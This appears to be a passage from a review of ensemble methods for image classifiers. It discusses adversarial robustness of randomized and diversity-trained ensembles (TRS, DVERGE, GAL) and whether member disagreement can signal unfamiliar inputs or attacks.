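*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) studied ensembles that use one randomly chosen member for each prediction. Members trained with TRS or DVERGE each resisted attacks made against the others, but an attack designed for randomised ensembles was much more successful against the ensemble than a standard one. Low transfer of attacks between members is therefore evidence that they differ, but it does not make the ensemble robust.

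### Resisting attacks and signalling unfamiliar inputs

The members of an ideal ensemble agree on the right class for an adversarial example, but disagree or are unsure about an image that belongs to none of the training classes. Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the other.

Adam and Speciel compare three ordinary networks with three copies of one network trained on adversarial examples, and note that the copies might well resist attacks better. But the copies never disagree, so their mutual information is zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

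The smoothness penalty in *TRS* may even weaken the uncertainty signal. It shrinks the members' gradients, which, by the first-order variance formula, reduces disagreement between members near the data.

Disagreement could still help to detect attacks. When a one-step attack on VGG-16 fooled two of the networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the two gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases. An ensemble of such networks would often be wrong, but its members would visibly disagree. But an attacker can remove this warning by targeting the networks together. When Liu and colleagues designed attacks to make four of the networks all give a chosen wrong label, each gave that label for 63% to 99% of the images.

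Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest applying GAL, without the usual classification loss, to examples from outside the training distribution, so that members would disagree on them. This use is closer to epistemic uncertainty, but they did not test it. Like output repulsion on unlabelled images, it would require the designer to guess which unfamiliar inputs matter.
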